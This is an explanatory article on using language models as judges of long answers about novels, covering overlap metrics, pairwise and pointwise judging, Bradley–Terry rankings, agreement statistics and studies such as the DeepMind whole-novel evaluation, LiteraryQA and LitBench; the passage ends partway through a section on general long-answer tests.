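# Language models as judges of long answers about literature: quoted evidence, answer order, length and self-preference

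## How does a language model compare two long answers about a book?

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, grades text written by other models or people. The grading model is called the judge model. Researchers use this method mainly for long-form answers, which are free-text answers of several sentences or more with no single correct wording. Most answers to interpretive questions about novels are of this kind. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024), a Google DeepMind study of whole novels by Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues, notes that human graders are too expensive to use at scale because they must know the book and ideally have some training in assessing reading comprehension. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) adds that judge models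 are appealing for narrative tasks because they don't need a reference text for comparison.

The usual method is pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. Combining many of these verdicts gives a ranking of the systems that wrote the answers.

### Why answer keys and word overlap fail

Early in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, the former convict Jean Valjean steals silver from Bishop Myriel, who has given him a bed for the night. The police bring him back, and the bishop tells them the silver was a gift. One question in the set Bohnet and colleagues generated is how this silverware symbolizes Valjean's struggle between his past and the new life he wants.

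Suppose an examiner's reference answer contains the sentence "The bishop's gift turns stolen silver into a promise to live honestly." A system's answer, "By lying to the police, Myriel binds Valjean to become a better man", captures the point of the scene but shares only three of the examiner's twelve words, "to", "the" and "a". The sentence "The bishop's gift turns stolen silver into a reason to live dishonestly" shares ten, although it contradicts the novel.

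BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, the standard automatic metrics, measure this kind of overlap in more elaborate ways and have the same problem. A correct paraphrase can score low or even zero, as Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli point out in *LiteraryQA* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 3,785 questions about 138 literary works. They compared how different metrics and human readers ranked question-answering systems, and every metric based on matching runs of words correlated poorly with the human rankings. The dataset's reference answers average about four tokens (the words and word fragments in which language models count text), so this result applies to short answers. The evidence on long answers is older and comes from outside literature. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) found that ROUGE-L could barely separate valid from invalid answers to everyday explanatory questions such as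 what causes traffic, probably because these questions have so many different valid answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers, and no existing metric predicted the experts' choices.

Overlap metrics do agree with human judgments on some tasks. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, they ranked systems much as people did, with correlations above 0.85, probably because so many of the answers consist of names. On German legal problems, *BenGER* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.7 between overlap metrics and human grades for 45 solutions. The human graders worked from the same reference solution as the metrics, so any sound grader would have shown some correlation. For a question about Hugo's silverware, an examiner could write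 a reference solution, but it would be only one of several defensible readings, and the metric would measure agreement with that examiner.

### The steps of a comparison

The experimenter first collects answers from both systems, which should receive the same questions and instructions about length. Bohnet and colleagues, for example, capped every answer to their questions about novels at five sentences. The experimenter then removes the systems' names and labels the answers "A" and "B".

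Next the experimenter decides what the judge sees besides the answers, which matters more for novels than for chat. A judge with nothing else to read can check an answer only against what its training data contained about the book, which is a great deal for *Les Misérables* and perhaps very little for a forgotten adventure story. A cheap improvement is retrieval, where a search program finds passages that share words with the question and the two answers, and the judge reads those too. Retrieval probably works better for a question about one scene than for one about a character's slow change, because evidence of the change is scattered over hundreds of pages. The experimenter can also give the judge the whole book, but *Les Misérables* is 732,000 tokens long, and the experimenter pays for them again with every comparison unless the system can store the text between calls.

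The judge also needs criteria. The default prompt in Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and leaves the judge to weigh them. The prompt in the DeepMind study puts accuracy against the book first, and uses relevance, detail and clarity to decide between answers that are both accurate. Yan, in *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, similarly separates faithfulness, or whether an answer keeps to its source, from helpfulness, and warns that an answer can be faithful without being helpful, for instance if it pastes in large pieces of the source without synthesizing them. Neither of the two prompts asks whether an answer contains evidence quotations (verbatim excerpts from the literary text that support a claim), so a judge that favours them does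 so without being told to.

Some experimenters also write a rubric, a list of what to look for, or add worked examples with the correct verdicts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes both. Worked examples lengthen the prompt, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiments they made each call about four times as expensive.

The judge then receives both answers in one prompt, one after the other. Because the order can sway the verdict, careful experimenters either randomize it or do an order swap, where the judge compares the same pair twice with the answers in opposite order. Under the stricter rule Zheng and colleagues used, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ.

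The choice of verdicts open to the judge can affect the result. Zheng and colleagues let the judge choose A, B or a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reserves the tie for answers that are truly indistinguishable and also asks the judge how confident it is. Bohnet and colleagues offered no tie in their main comparison of answers about novels. Their judge could return "None" if both answers contained errors, and they left those pairs out of the ranking even when one answer was much worse than the other.

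A judge that is allowed to declare a tie may rarely do so. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well and asked four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families which answer followed them better. The models declared a tie in only 2.4 to 7.3 per cent of cases. When the same models scored each answer separately, they gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. Formatting is far easier to check than a reading of a novel, but the result is a reason to distrust a narrow preference between two literary answers of similar quality.

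Most prompts also ask for reasons. A language model produces each word based on the words before it, so the reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. Wolfe, in *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, therefore recommends asking for the explanation before the score. Practice varies widely. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test for judge models, includes a "vanilla" judge that gives only a preference and the Arena-Hard judge, which writes its own answer to the question before analysing the two candidates. Writing an answer first has worked well in mathematics. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 when it first solved the problem within the same prompt, and in 3 when it was given a solution it had written separately. This gain seems unlikely to carry over to literature, where the judge's own answer is only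 one more interpretation and may lead it to mark down a good answer that interprets the book differently.

Finally, a program extracts the verdict from the judge's text. The prompt therefore specifies a format, such as a letter in double square brackets or a JSON record (a standard layout of labelled fields) with one field for the winner and one for the evidence. Early judges sometimes broke the format. In one 2023 test, the program could not read up to 3.8 per cent of the outputs from Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, but it could read all of GPT-4's.

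### Scoring one answer at a time

A pairwise judge receives a question and two answers and chooses between them. The main alternative is pointwise scoring, in which the judge receives a question and only one answer and rates it on a scale that may run from 1 to 7, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. Either kind of judge can also receive a reference answer, where one exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists pairwise, pointwise and reference-guided judging as the three common formats, three years after Zheng and colleagues set them out.

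Pointwise scoring is cheaper because it needs only one call per answer, however many systems take part. But a judge may give an 8 to two answers that differ in ways a reader would notice immediately, and an 8 can mean something different with another judge model. Yan observes that people, too, find it easier to compare two answers than to assign absolute ratings, and are more consistent when comparing.

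Comparing two answers directly can magnify differences that have nothing to do with the criteria. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chat answers, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35 per cent of cases when the judge compared the answers directly (pairwise) and in about 9 per cent when it scored each one separately (pointwise). Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which cannot happen with separate scores. Researchers disagree about whether pairwise judging still ranks systems better.

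### From verdicts to numbers

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that an answer or system wins. *PublicAgent* (2025), which compares machine-written data reports, counts a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Under that rule, a system with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties has a win rate of 60 per cent. Discarding the ties raises it to 62.5 per cent. Published win rates use both methods, so two figures may not be comparable even when the judge and the questions are the same.

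A tie is weak evidence that two systems are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three collections of human votes on chatbot answers, in which 30 to 40 per cent of the contests ended in a draw. The chance of a draw had almost no relation to how close the two systems' ratings were. It depended more on the question. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones, while the most subjective questions produced somewhat more outright wins and losses. If this holds for literature, questions about themes should produce fewer ties than questions about plot, whatever the systems' relative strength.

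A win rate also depends on the opposition, since beating a weak system 80 per cent of the time is no great achievement. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 now common in chess and Go, deals with this by giving each system i a single positive strength s_i and assuming that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A system of strength 3 should thus beat a system of strength 1 in 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of comparisons. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same figure. If a third system has strength 6, the model predicts that it will beat the first in 67 per cent of comparisons and the second in 86 per cent, even if the experimenter never compared the third system with the second.

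In practice only the verdicts are known, so a fitting program searches for the strengths that make those verdicts most probable. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, the program maximizes the sum of w_ij × [ln s_i − ln(s_i + s_j)] over all pairs. The basic formula does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena, a website on which people vote between chatbots, has counted a draw as both a win and a loss for each chatbot, which pulls the two ratings together. Because the formula gives each system only one number, it also cannot represent circular preferences or show that a system is strong on character and weak on symbolism.

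Comparing every pair among n systems on c questions takes c·n(n−1)/2 calls to the judge. Seven systems make 21 pairs, so 200 questions take 4,200 calls, compared with 1,400 for pointwise scoring, which scores each answer separately. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the 4,200 calls to 8,400. If every prompt included the whole of *Les Misérables*, the judge would process about three billion tokens over 4,200 calls.

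None of these figures reveals whether the judge is right. To test that, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts they treat as correct, which may come from people, an answer key or other models. Raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

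Kappa measures how much two raters agree after correcting for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters each prefer answer A in 80 of 100 pairs, they would agree on about 68 pairs even if each picked at random with those odds (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In one experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo judged 500 pairs of answers without access to the novel. They agreed on 71.2 per cent of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.302, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59 per cent.

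### Where the method came from

Model judging in its present form dates from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Wolfe, a long paper on GPT-4's abilities appeared within ten days and included a brief test of the model as a judge, in which it agreed with human raters only slightly more than half the time, although the raters could declare ties and GPT-4 could not. The makers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, then had GPT-4 rate their system against others on 80 questions. In their hybrid method, GPT-4 saw two answers together but gave each a score out of ten.

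Within months, the same group studied the idea systematically. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. They compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 expert votes from MT-Bench and 3,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, and reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Ten of the 80 MT-Bench questions concern the humanities and social sciences, and the benchmark does not test the reading of whole novels.

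Their paper also described three biases that researchers have studied ever since. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it appears first or second. Length bias, which the paper called "verbosity bias", is a tendency to favour the longer answer more than its content justifies. Self-preference, which it called "self-enhancement bias", is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies.

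Later benchmarks kept the pairwise format and changed the questions. AlpacaEval, also from 2023, compares each system with a fixed baseline on 805 instructions and reports a win rate. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 difficult questions taken from Chatbot Arena. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which describes Arena-Hard, explores using panels of several judge models in place of one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced the release of 100,000 votes. The site, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026, has since reported more than 82 million and now keeps separate leaderboards for text, search, documents and agents. People still cast the votes, so developers of judge models use them as reference labels.

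Other researchers have trained models specifically to judge. *FairJudge* (2026) lists PandaLM and JudgeLM among the early examples, and Prometheus, which grades against a rubric the user supplies, among the later ones. NovelCritique, a small model that Yang and Jin trained on readers' reviews in 2025, comes closest to a specialized judge of fiction. According to the survey of narrative methods, its ratings of book-length stories were closer to human ratings than those of the much larger GPT-4o. However, it rates stories, not answers to questions about them.

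## What happened when a model judged answers about whole novels?

The closest early test of a judge model on answers about novels came from Google DeepMind in May 2024. Bohnet and colleagues had a language model write questions about two books, collected answers from three models, and used a model that could take in an entire novel to decide which answers were better. Answers from a system given the whole book beat those from systems given a few passages or none, and later work with newer models suggests the same. Whether the judge's individual verdicts were sound is much less clear, because the study includes no human check of them for either novel.

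### Questions that leave out the names

The first book was *Les Misérables*. The second was *The Wild Huntress*, a 230,000-token adventure novel by Mayne Reid about two sisters in the American West. Bohnet and colleagues picked it because it is less popular and has little presence online, so the models had probably seen far less about it in training.

A program first worked out which characters, places and events each book mentions most often, counting pronouns as well as names. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then Google's long-context model, wrote questions about each one without using its name. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean became the "redeemed soul", and Fantine, a young mother whom poverty drives into prostitution, became the "fallen woman". Gemini was told to write questions about themes, symbols and the consequences of early decisions that a reader could not answer from a single passage. It wrote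 1,117 questions about *Les Misérables* and 1,000 about *The Wild Huntress*.

The questions are more repetitive than those totals suggest. Of the twenty examples printed for *Les Misérables*, three ask how the novel explores societal injustice. Two others are nearly identical and ask about the relationship between Fantine and Bishop Myriel, who never meet in the novel. The judge made the same mistake in one of its verdicts. The study's confidence intervals for accuracy treat the questions as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

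Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 then answered in at most five sentences, either from memory or from up to 4,000 tokens of passages found by a word-matching search and arranged in the order of the book. Gemini also answered with the whole novel in its prompt and served as the judge, because it was the only publicly available model at the time that could take a whole novel as input.

### Scoring each answer against the book

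Bohnet and colleagues began with pointwise scoring, in which Gemini read the whole book, a question and one answer, and decided whether the text supported the answer. The table gives the share of answers Gemini accepted.

| System | What it had | *Les Misérables* | *The Wild Huntress* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | memory only | 87.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3 | retrieved passages | 85.6% | 72.2% |
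| GPT-4 Turbo | retrieved passages | 84.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | whole book | 92.2% | 90.0% |

Access to the book made a very large difference for the obscure novel. It raised Gemini's accuracy on *Les Misérables* by only 4.5 percentage points, because the model had already learned the story in training. Even with more than a thousand questions, the only consistently significant differences on *Les Misérables* were between the whole-book system and the others.

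A yes-or-no score can't separate systems well when nearly every answer gets a yes. For example, someone who writes that an act of kindness changed Valjean is correct, and so is someone who names the bishop, describes the gift of the silver and explains what Valjean did afterwards. Most readers would prefer the second answer, but both get the same score. Bohnet and colleagues turned to pairwise comparison to capture that difference.

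### Choosing between two answers

For each comparison, Gemini received the whole novel again, with the two answers in random order. The prompt ranked accuracy above relevance, detail and clarity, and Gemini had to support its verdict with excerpts from the novel.

The prompt's output format put the verdict before the explanation and excerpts, so they could help a person check the verdict but could not improve it.

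Bohnet and colleagues compared every pair of systems on the same 200 questions and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. On *Les Misérables*, Gemini with the whole book had a strength of 3.4733, and Gemini with retrieved passages had 0.8159. The predicted win probability for the whole-book system is

3.4733 / (3.4733 + 0.8159) = 0.81.

The figure was 74 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo with retrieved passages. The two figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Gemini about 60 per cent of the time if both worked from passages. The ranking for *The Wild Huntress* led to similar conclusions.

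Pairwise judging turned a gap of a few points into a clear order, but that doesn't make the order more accurate. A judge that always chose the longer answer would also produce a clear order if some systems usually wrote more than others. Without human verdicts, we can't tell how much of the 81 per cent reflects a better reading of Hugo.

Part of the margin comes from refusals, which any judge can tell are worse than full answers. Gemini with retrieved passages declined to answer one of the questions about Fantine and the bishop, on the grounds that its passages mentioned neither a "fallen woman" nor a "man of God". A search that matches words will often fail on a question that avoids names, and Bohnet and colleagues deliberately made their questions hard for retrieval. The paper doesn't give the number of refusals, so the 81 per cent is best read as a result about this kind of question and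 this simple kind of search.

The published verdicts on *The Wild Huntress* show the judge handling a harder choice. One question asks how the elder sister, Marian Holt, changes from a victim of betrayal into a skilled huntress, and what this symbolizes. Gemini's whole-book answer to it appears in three comparisons:

- Against GPT-4 Turbo working from memory, the judge called both answers accurate and preferred GPT-4's, mainly because it described hunting as "traditionally seen as a male domain".
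- Against Claude 3 working from memory, it again called both accurate and preferred Gemini's, which had more detail from the story.
- Against Gemini with retrieved passages, it returned "None", the verdict for two faulty answers. Its reason was that the novel never says Marian learned to hunt after the betrayal, and suggests that she grew up with such skills.

The whole-book answer was the same each time, so the judge either missed an error twice or reported one that wasn't there the third time. If the third verdict is right, the question is faulty, because it presupposes a change that the judge could not find in the book. The first verdict is also troubling, because GPT-4's winning remark about hunting would fit almost any novel with a huntress in it, and a model could write it without having read this one. GPT-4's answer was also longer, at 120 words to Gemini's 101, because the five-sentence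 limit did not restrict sentence length.

Dropping the "None" pairs also affected the ranking, though probably not much for *Les Misérables*, where most answers passed the accuracy test. For *The Wild Huntress*, Gemini failed on 72.7 per cent of questions when answering from memory, and Claude 3 failed on 27.8 per cent when given passages. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about a fifth of the questions (0.727 × 0.278 ≈ 0.20). The comparison between them would use only the other four fifths, which are the easier questions.

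### Would another judge have agreed?

Gemini wrote the questions, some of the answers and all the verdicts in the rankings for the two novels. To test whether this affected the rankings, Bohnet and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answer questions about *Les Misérables* from memory and then both judge 500 pairs of these answers. They ran the test once without the novel and once with retrieved passages, then repeated the second version with the system labels swapped. Separately, they measured how often Gemini agreed with itself when it had the whole book.

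| Judges | What they read | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo | answers only | 71.2% | 0.302 | 59% |
| Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo | retrieved passages | 75.4% | 0.497 | 51% |
| Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo | retrieved passages, labels swapped | 76.2% | 0.477 | 54% |
| Gemini and itself | whole book | 86% | 0.598 | 65% |

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the last column:

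chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ),

which for the first row is (0.712 − 0.302) / (1 − 0.302) = 0.587, or about 59 per cent. Without the novel, then, the two judges agreed only about 12 points more often than their overall leanings would have produced by luck. With passages the advantage over chance doubled to about 24 points, although raw agreement rose by only 4. Giving the judges some of the text helped more than the raw percentages suggest.

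Even so, these figures do not measure self-preference. Ignoring any "None" verdicts, if both judges chose Gemini's answer 71 per cent of the time, chance agreement would be 59 per cent, and neither judge would have favoured Gemini more than the other. If Gemini instead chose its own answer 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 chose Gemini's answer 64.5 per cent of the time, chance agreement would still be 59 per cent, but Gemini would have chosen its own answers 15.5 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. The same agreement and kappa are possible in both cases. Telling them apart requires controlled tests with an independent measure of which answer is better.

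Swapping the labels also doesn't rule out a bias towards the first answer. The two judges agreed about equally often in either arrangement, but they would also have done so if both favoured whichever answer came first. It would be more useful to know how often each judge changed its own verdict after the swap.

Self-preference can't easily explain the study's main result of 81 per cent, because Gemini wrote both of the answers being compared. It could have affected the 74 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo. Neither figure rules out the possibility that a model misreads a chapter in the same way when it answers a question and when it judges the answer, and so rates a wrong answer as correct.

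With all of *Les Misérables* in the prompt, Gemini contradicted itself on about one pair in seven. Much of that noise averages out over 200 questions, but it makes a single verdict less reliable for a student or editor who wants to compare two essays.

### A check against human answers

Bohnet and colleagues tested the judge against human work on another dataset, NarrativeQA. Crowd workers used Wikipedia plot summaries to write its 46,765 questions and answers about 1,567 books and film scripts. The systems had to answer in one sentence at most. The test therefore covers whether answers get the plot right, and it offers little evidence on how well the judge assesses paragraphs about symbolism.

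The researchers drew 500 questions and compared two ways of judging answers. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini saw the human answer but not the story. In the second, Gemini read the whole story but did not see the human answer. A manual inspection of 300 examples found 95 per cent agreement between ratings from the first method and the human answers. When Gemini had written its answers with the full text, the first method accepted close to 65 per cent of them and the second accepted more.

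Bohnet and colleagues looked at ten random cases in which the key-based judges had rejected Gemini's answer and the story-based judge had accepted it. By their count, the human answer was wholly or partly wrong in nine, which suggests that these disagreements came more from errors in the human answers than from Gemini being lenient towards its own. One question was how a surfer named Grommet dies in *Point Break*. The human answer was that he falls while rock climbing, and Gemini's was that someone shoots him during a bank robbery. The script is from the 1991 film, in which he is shot, but the crowd worker had used a summary of the 2015 remake.

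In the tenth case, Gemini, as judge, wrongly accepted its own answer that Peter Pan thought a pram was something to sit in. In the book, he mistakes it for an animal.

However, the figure of nine out of ten overstates how often the answer key was wrong. Crowd workers gave the age of Anne's youngest daughter in *Rilla of Ingleside* as about 15, while Gemini said 19. She is nearly 15 when the book begins and 19 towards its end, so the question is at fault. In *Dog Day Afternoon*, both the bank robber's mother and a detective try to make him surrender, and Bohnet and colleagues themselves call both answers correct. Gemini's answers were still defensible in these cases, which supports the judge. But the ten cases are a small sample of one kind of disagreement, so they cannot show how often both kinds of judge accepted a wrong answer.

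Later work confirmed that NarrativeQA has serious faults. Bonomo and colleagues checked the 177 books in its test set and found 8 with the wrong summary. After they removed these, along with plays and non-narrative texts, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 1,608 (38 per cent) of the remaining 4,223 question-and-answer pairs. Many of the changes only reworded questions or answers that human annotators had found acceptable, so the true error rate is lower, but it is still high enough that a judge that disagrees with the answer key may well be right.

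The pairwise rankings on NarrativeQA gave less reason to trust the judge. Bohnet and colleagues ranked seven systems twice, once with GPT-4 Turbo judging from the human answers and once with Gemini judging from the full text. Both rankings broadly put the systems working from memory at the bottom, those with retrieved passages in the middle, and Gemini with the full text at the top. The exception was Claude 3 with retrieved passages, which did much better when Gemini was the judge. Claude tended to add details, and Gemini chose its answers even over shorter ones that were also correct.

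Some of the added details were useful. Asked what happened to a trading ship in the waters of Kush, Gemini answered that pirates attacked it. Claude added that they were led by Belit, the Queen of the Black Coast, who also appears in one of the human answers. Other details were padding, as when Claude was asked how three characters escape from an island of dinosaurs and added that the dinosaurs were pursuing them, though "helicopter" would have been enough. Gemini seems to have rewarded detail even though the prompt printed for this comparison, unlike the one for the two novels, has no criterion for it and instructs the judge to return "Equal" when both answers are correct.

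### Later tests on whole books

A month after the DeepMind study, *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models could check a statement against a novel. The method needs no judge. Readers wrote pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, about 67 books, almost all published in 2023 or 2024. A model read the whole book, labelled each claim separately and scored only if it got both right. Random guessing would get 25 per cent of pairs right.

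GPT-4o scored highest, at 55.8 per cent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.1 per cent. Other people who had read the same books checked 152 of the claims and agreed with the original label on 148. Gemini recognized 83.7 per cent of the false claims but only 59.7 per cent of the true ones, so it rejected true claims too often. Karpinska and colleagues also checked a sample of 46 of Gemini's correct labels and found that 13 came with a wrong explanation.

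These results weaken the case for Gemini as a judge of accuracy, which was the first criterion in the DeepMind prompt. A judge that rejects true statements will return "None" too often, and it may mark an answer down for being specific. The closed models also did worst on claims that required the whole book, as the DeepMind questions were meant to. They got 41.6 per cent of those pairs right, against 59.8 per cent where one or two sentences were enough to check the claim. On the other hand, the readers' false claims differed from the true ones by a single detail, and telling them apart is harder than choosing between a rich answer and a vague one. *Les Misérables* was also in Gemini's training data, unlike most of the recent novels.

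Models have since become better at reading. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6 per cent correctly with the whole book, 60.6 per cent when it could search repeatedly, and 50.1 per cent with passages from a single search. The advantage of the whole book therefore remains with a better search method and a test with an answer key, but it depends on the model. GPT-4.1 mini did no better with the whole book (49.6 per cent) than with repeated searches (50.1 per cent).

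*SagaScale* also deals with the problem that made *Les Misérables* a poor test. Du and colleagues asked four strong models every question without the book and discarded any question that even one of them got right. This removed most of the original 11,584 questions, and no model scored above 11.7 per cent from memory on those that remained. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026) instead reports memory as a separate baseline. A model without the text answered 44.1 per cent of its literary questions correctly, according to a judge model, but none of those answers passed a check for fully verbatim evidence.

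Judging is easier in these newer tests because the questions have definite answers. GPT-4o, the judge in *SagaScale*, agreed with the researchers' labels on 100 answers with a kappa of 0.92. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) breaks novels into a tree of key facts and reports more than 90 per cent agreement with experts. Neither figure applies to a judge choosing between two readings of Marian Holt, and Du and colleagues filtered out source material containing subjective interpretation. For comparisons of that kind, *LitSeg* (2026) uses literary professionals. Its guidelines put accuracy first and informativeness second, much as the DeepMind prompt did, and warn the experts that the reference answer may be wrong.

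## How often do model judges agree with human readers?

In two large tests published in 2026, the best judge models chose the same long answer as people in 62 to 70 per cent of pairs. That is well below the 80 per cent that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 for GPT-4 judging chat answers. One of the newer tests deliberately used answers of similar quality and allowed ties, and the other relied on noisy website votes.

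Neither test was about literature. On literary texts, researchers have compared model judges with people on short answers about plot and on whole stories. They have also had literature students compare answers, but no model judged the same pairs. No published study seems to have had literary readers and a model compare the same long interpretations of a novel, which would be the most useful experiment.

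### Short answers about literary works

In the closest test, Bonomo and colleagues drew 500 questions from LiteraryQA and collected answers from seven models. Two of the researchers scored all 3,500 answers from 1 to 5. Three model judges then scored the same answers with the same rubric: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, a small open model trained for grading.

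The researchers averaged the scores for each system and checked whether the judge ranked the seven systems in the same order as the people did. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Seven systems form 21 pairs. If a judge puts 14 pairs in the same order as human readers and 7 in the reverse order, its tau is (14 − 7)/21 = 0.33. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, and random rankings give 0 on average.

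| Judge or metric | Reference answers only | With a summary of the book | 95% interval with the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.90 |
| METEOR | 0.44 | – | – |

A judge with a reference answer can grade another answer without any information about the book, because it only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. But METEOR, which matches words, including synonyms and different forms of the same word, did about as well as the three judges. The judges did better when they also had a summary of the book and could accept any answer it supported. GPT-4.1 then put about 16 pairs in the same order as humans did, up from about 14.

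An example printed in *LitSeg* suggests why the summary helped. The question is what will prove Clifford's innocence in Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables*, and the reference answer is "New evidence in the crime." One system answered that Clifford's own death would prove it. Another answered that the Judge's death would, because it resembled the earlier death that Clifford was blamed for. The second answer is right, but a judge with only the reference would have little reason to prefer it. With a good plot summary, the judge can tell which answer is right. A summary would probably help much less with a question about imagery or tone, which summaries leave out.

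With only seven systems, the intervals are too wide to show that Prometheus is a better judge than GPT-4.1. The human raters had also helped to build the dataset. Most importantly, tau compares averages over 500 answers, so it doesn't measure how often a judge was wrong about an individual answer.

### What literature students preferred

The human comparisons in *LitSeg* come closer to literary judgement. *LitSeg* presents a method of cutting books into passages for a retrieval system and tests whether better passages lead to better answers. The researchers suspected that automatic scores penalized answers that were richer than the short reference, so they recruited graduate students of literature. Five students compared 1,300 pairs of answers, using a short extract from the book. Three others, who already knew the books, compared 1,500 pairs of answers to LiteraryQA questions and could consult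 the full text.

Under their guideline, an answer fails if it invents events, takes a character's deception at face value or accepts a false assumption in the question. For example, an answer would fail if it said Bishop Myriel had given Valjean the silver before the arrest, because that repeats the bishop's lie as fact. If only one answer passes, it wins. If both pass, the winner is the one that covers more of the relevant facts, follows an event through to its end or gives a more precise detail. The students could declare a tie if both answers failed or were nearly the same.

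The students preferred answers based on the new method's passages, with a win rate of 59.8 per cent on LiteraryQA against an earlier method, LumberChunker. The two systems' automatic accuracy scores differed by only 1.3 percentage points (44.8 to 43.5 per cent). Readers evidently noticed differences that the score did not reflect, but no model judged the same pairs, so it is unclear whether a model would have detected them.

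The guideline also affects how to interpret any future comparison with a model. Readers following it should prefer the more detailed of two accurate answers, so a judge model that generally favors detail would often agree with them, even if it couldn't identify which details mattered to the book.

### Stories instead of answers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of short stories, rather than on answers about literature. The stories came from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt, and users' upvotes determined which story in each pair was labelled as preferred. The preferred story always had a clear lead in upvotes, even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. The researchers also removed pairs until the longer story was no more likely to win than the shorter one.

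Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the votes on 73 per cent of pairs, the best result for an off-the-shelf model. GPT-4.1 reached 70 per cent and the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 58 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Judges that the researchers trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78 per cent.

The trained judges seem to have learned the preferences of that forum's users more than what makes writing good in general. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they chose the judge's best pick only 56.4 per cent of the time. On five other collections of human preferences, the trained judge's accuracy ranged from 47 to 67 per cent.

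A trained judge's accuracy also fell to 72 per cent when it wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. This is a counterexample to Wolfe's advice to ask for the explanation first, at least where the verdict is largely a matter of taste.

The 73 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well judges would assess answers about novels, because an answer, unlike a story, can get the novel's plot wrong.

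### Long answers on other subjects

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest of the general tests. It contains 7,323 pairs of long answers to 1,618 questions, drawn from English explanations on Reddit and from Chinese exam papers in subjects such as history, law and medicine. The answers in each pair had similar votes or marks, or were written by models of similar ability. Human annotators identified the key points in a reference answer, then chose the answer that covered them better or declared a tie. The model judges also received the reference and could declare a tie.

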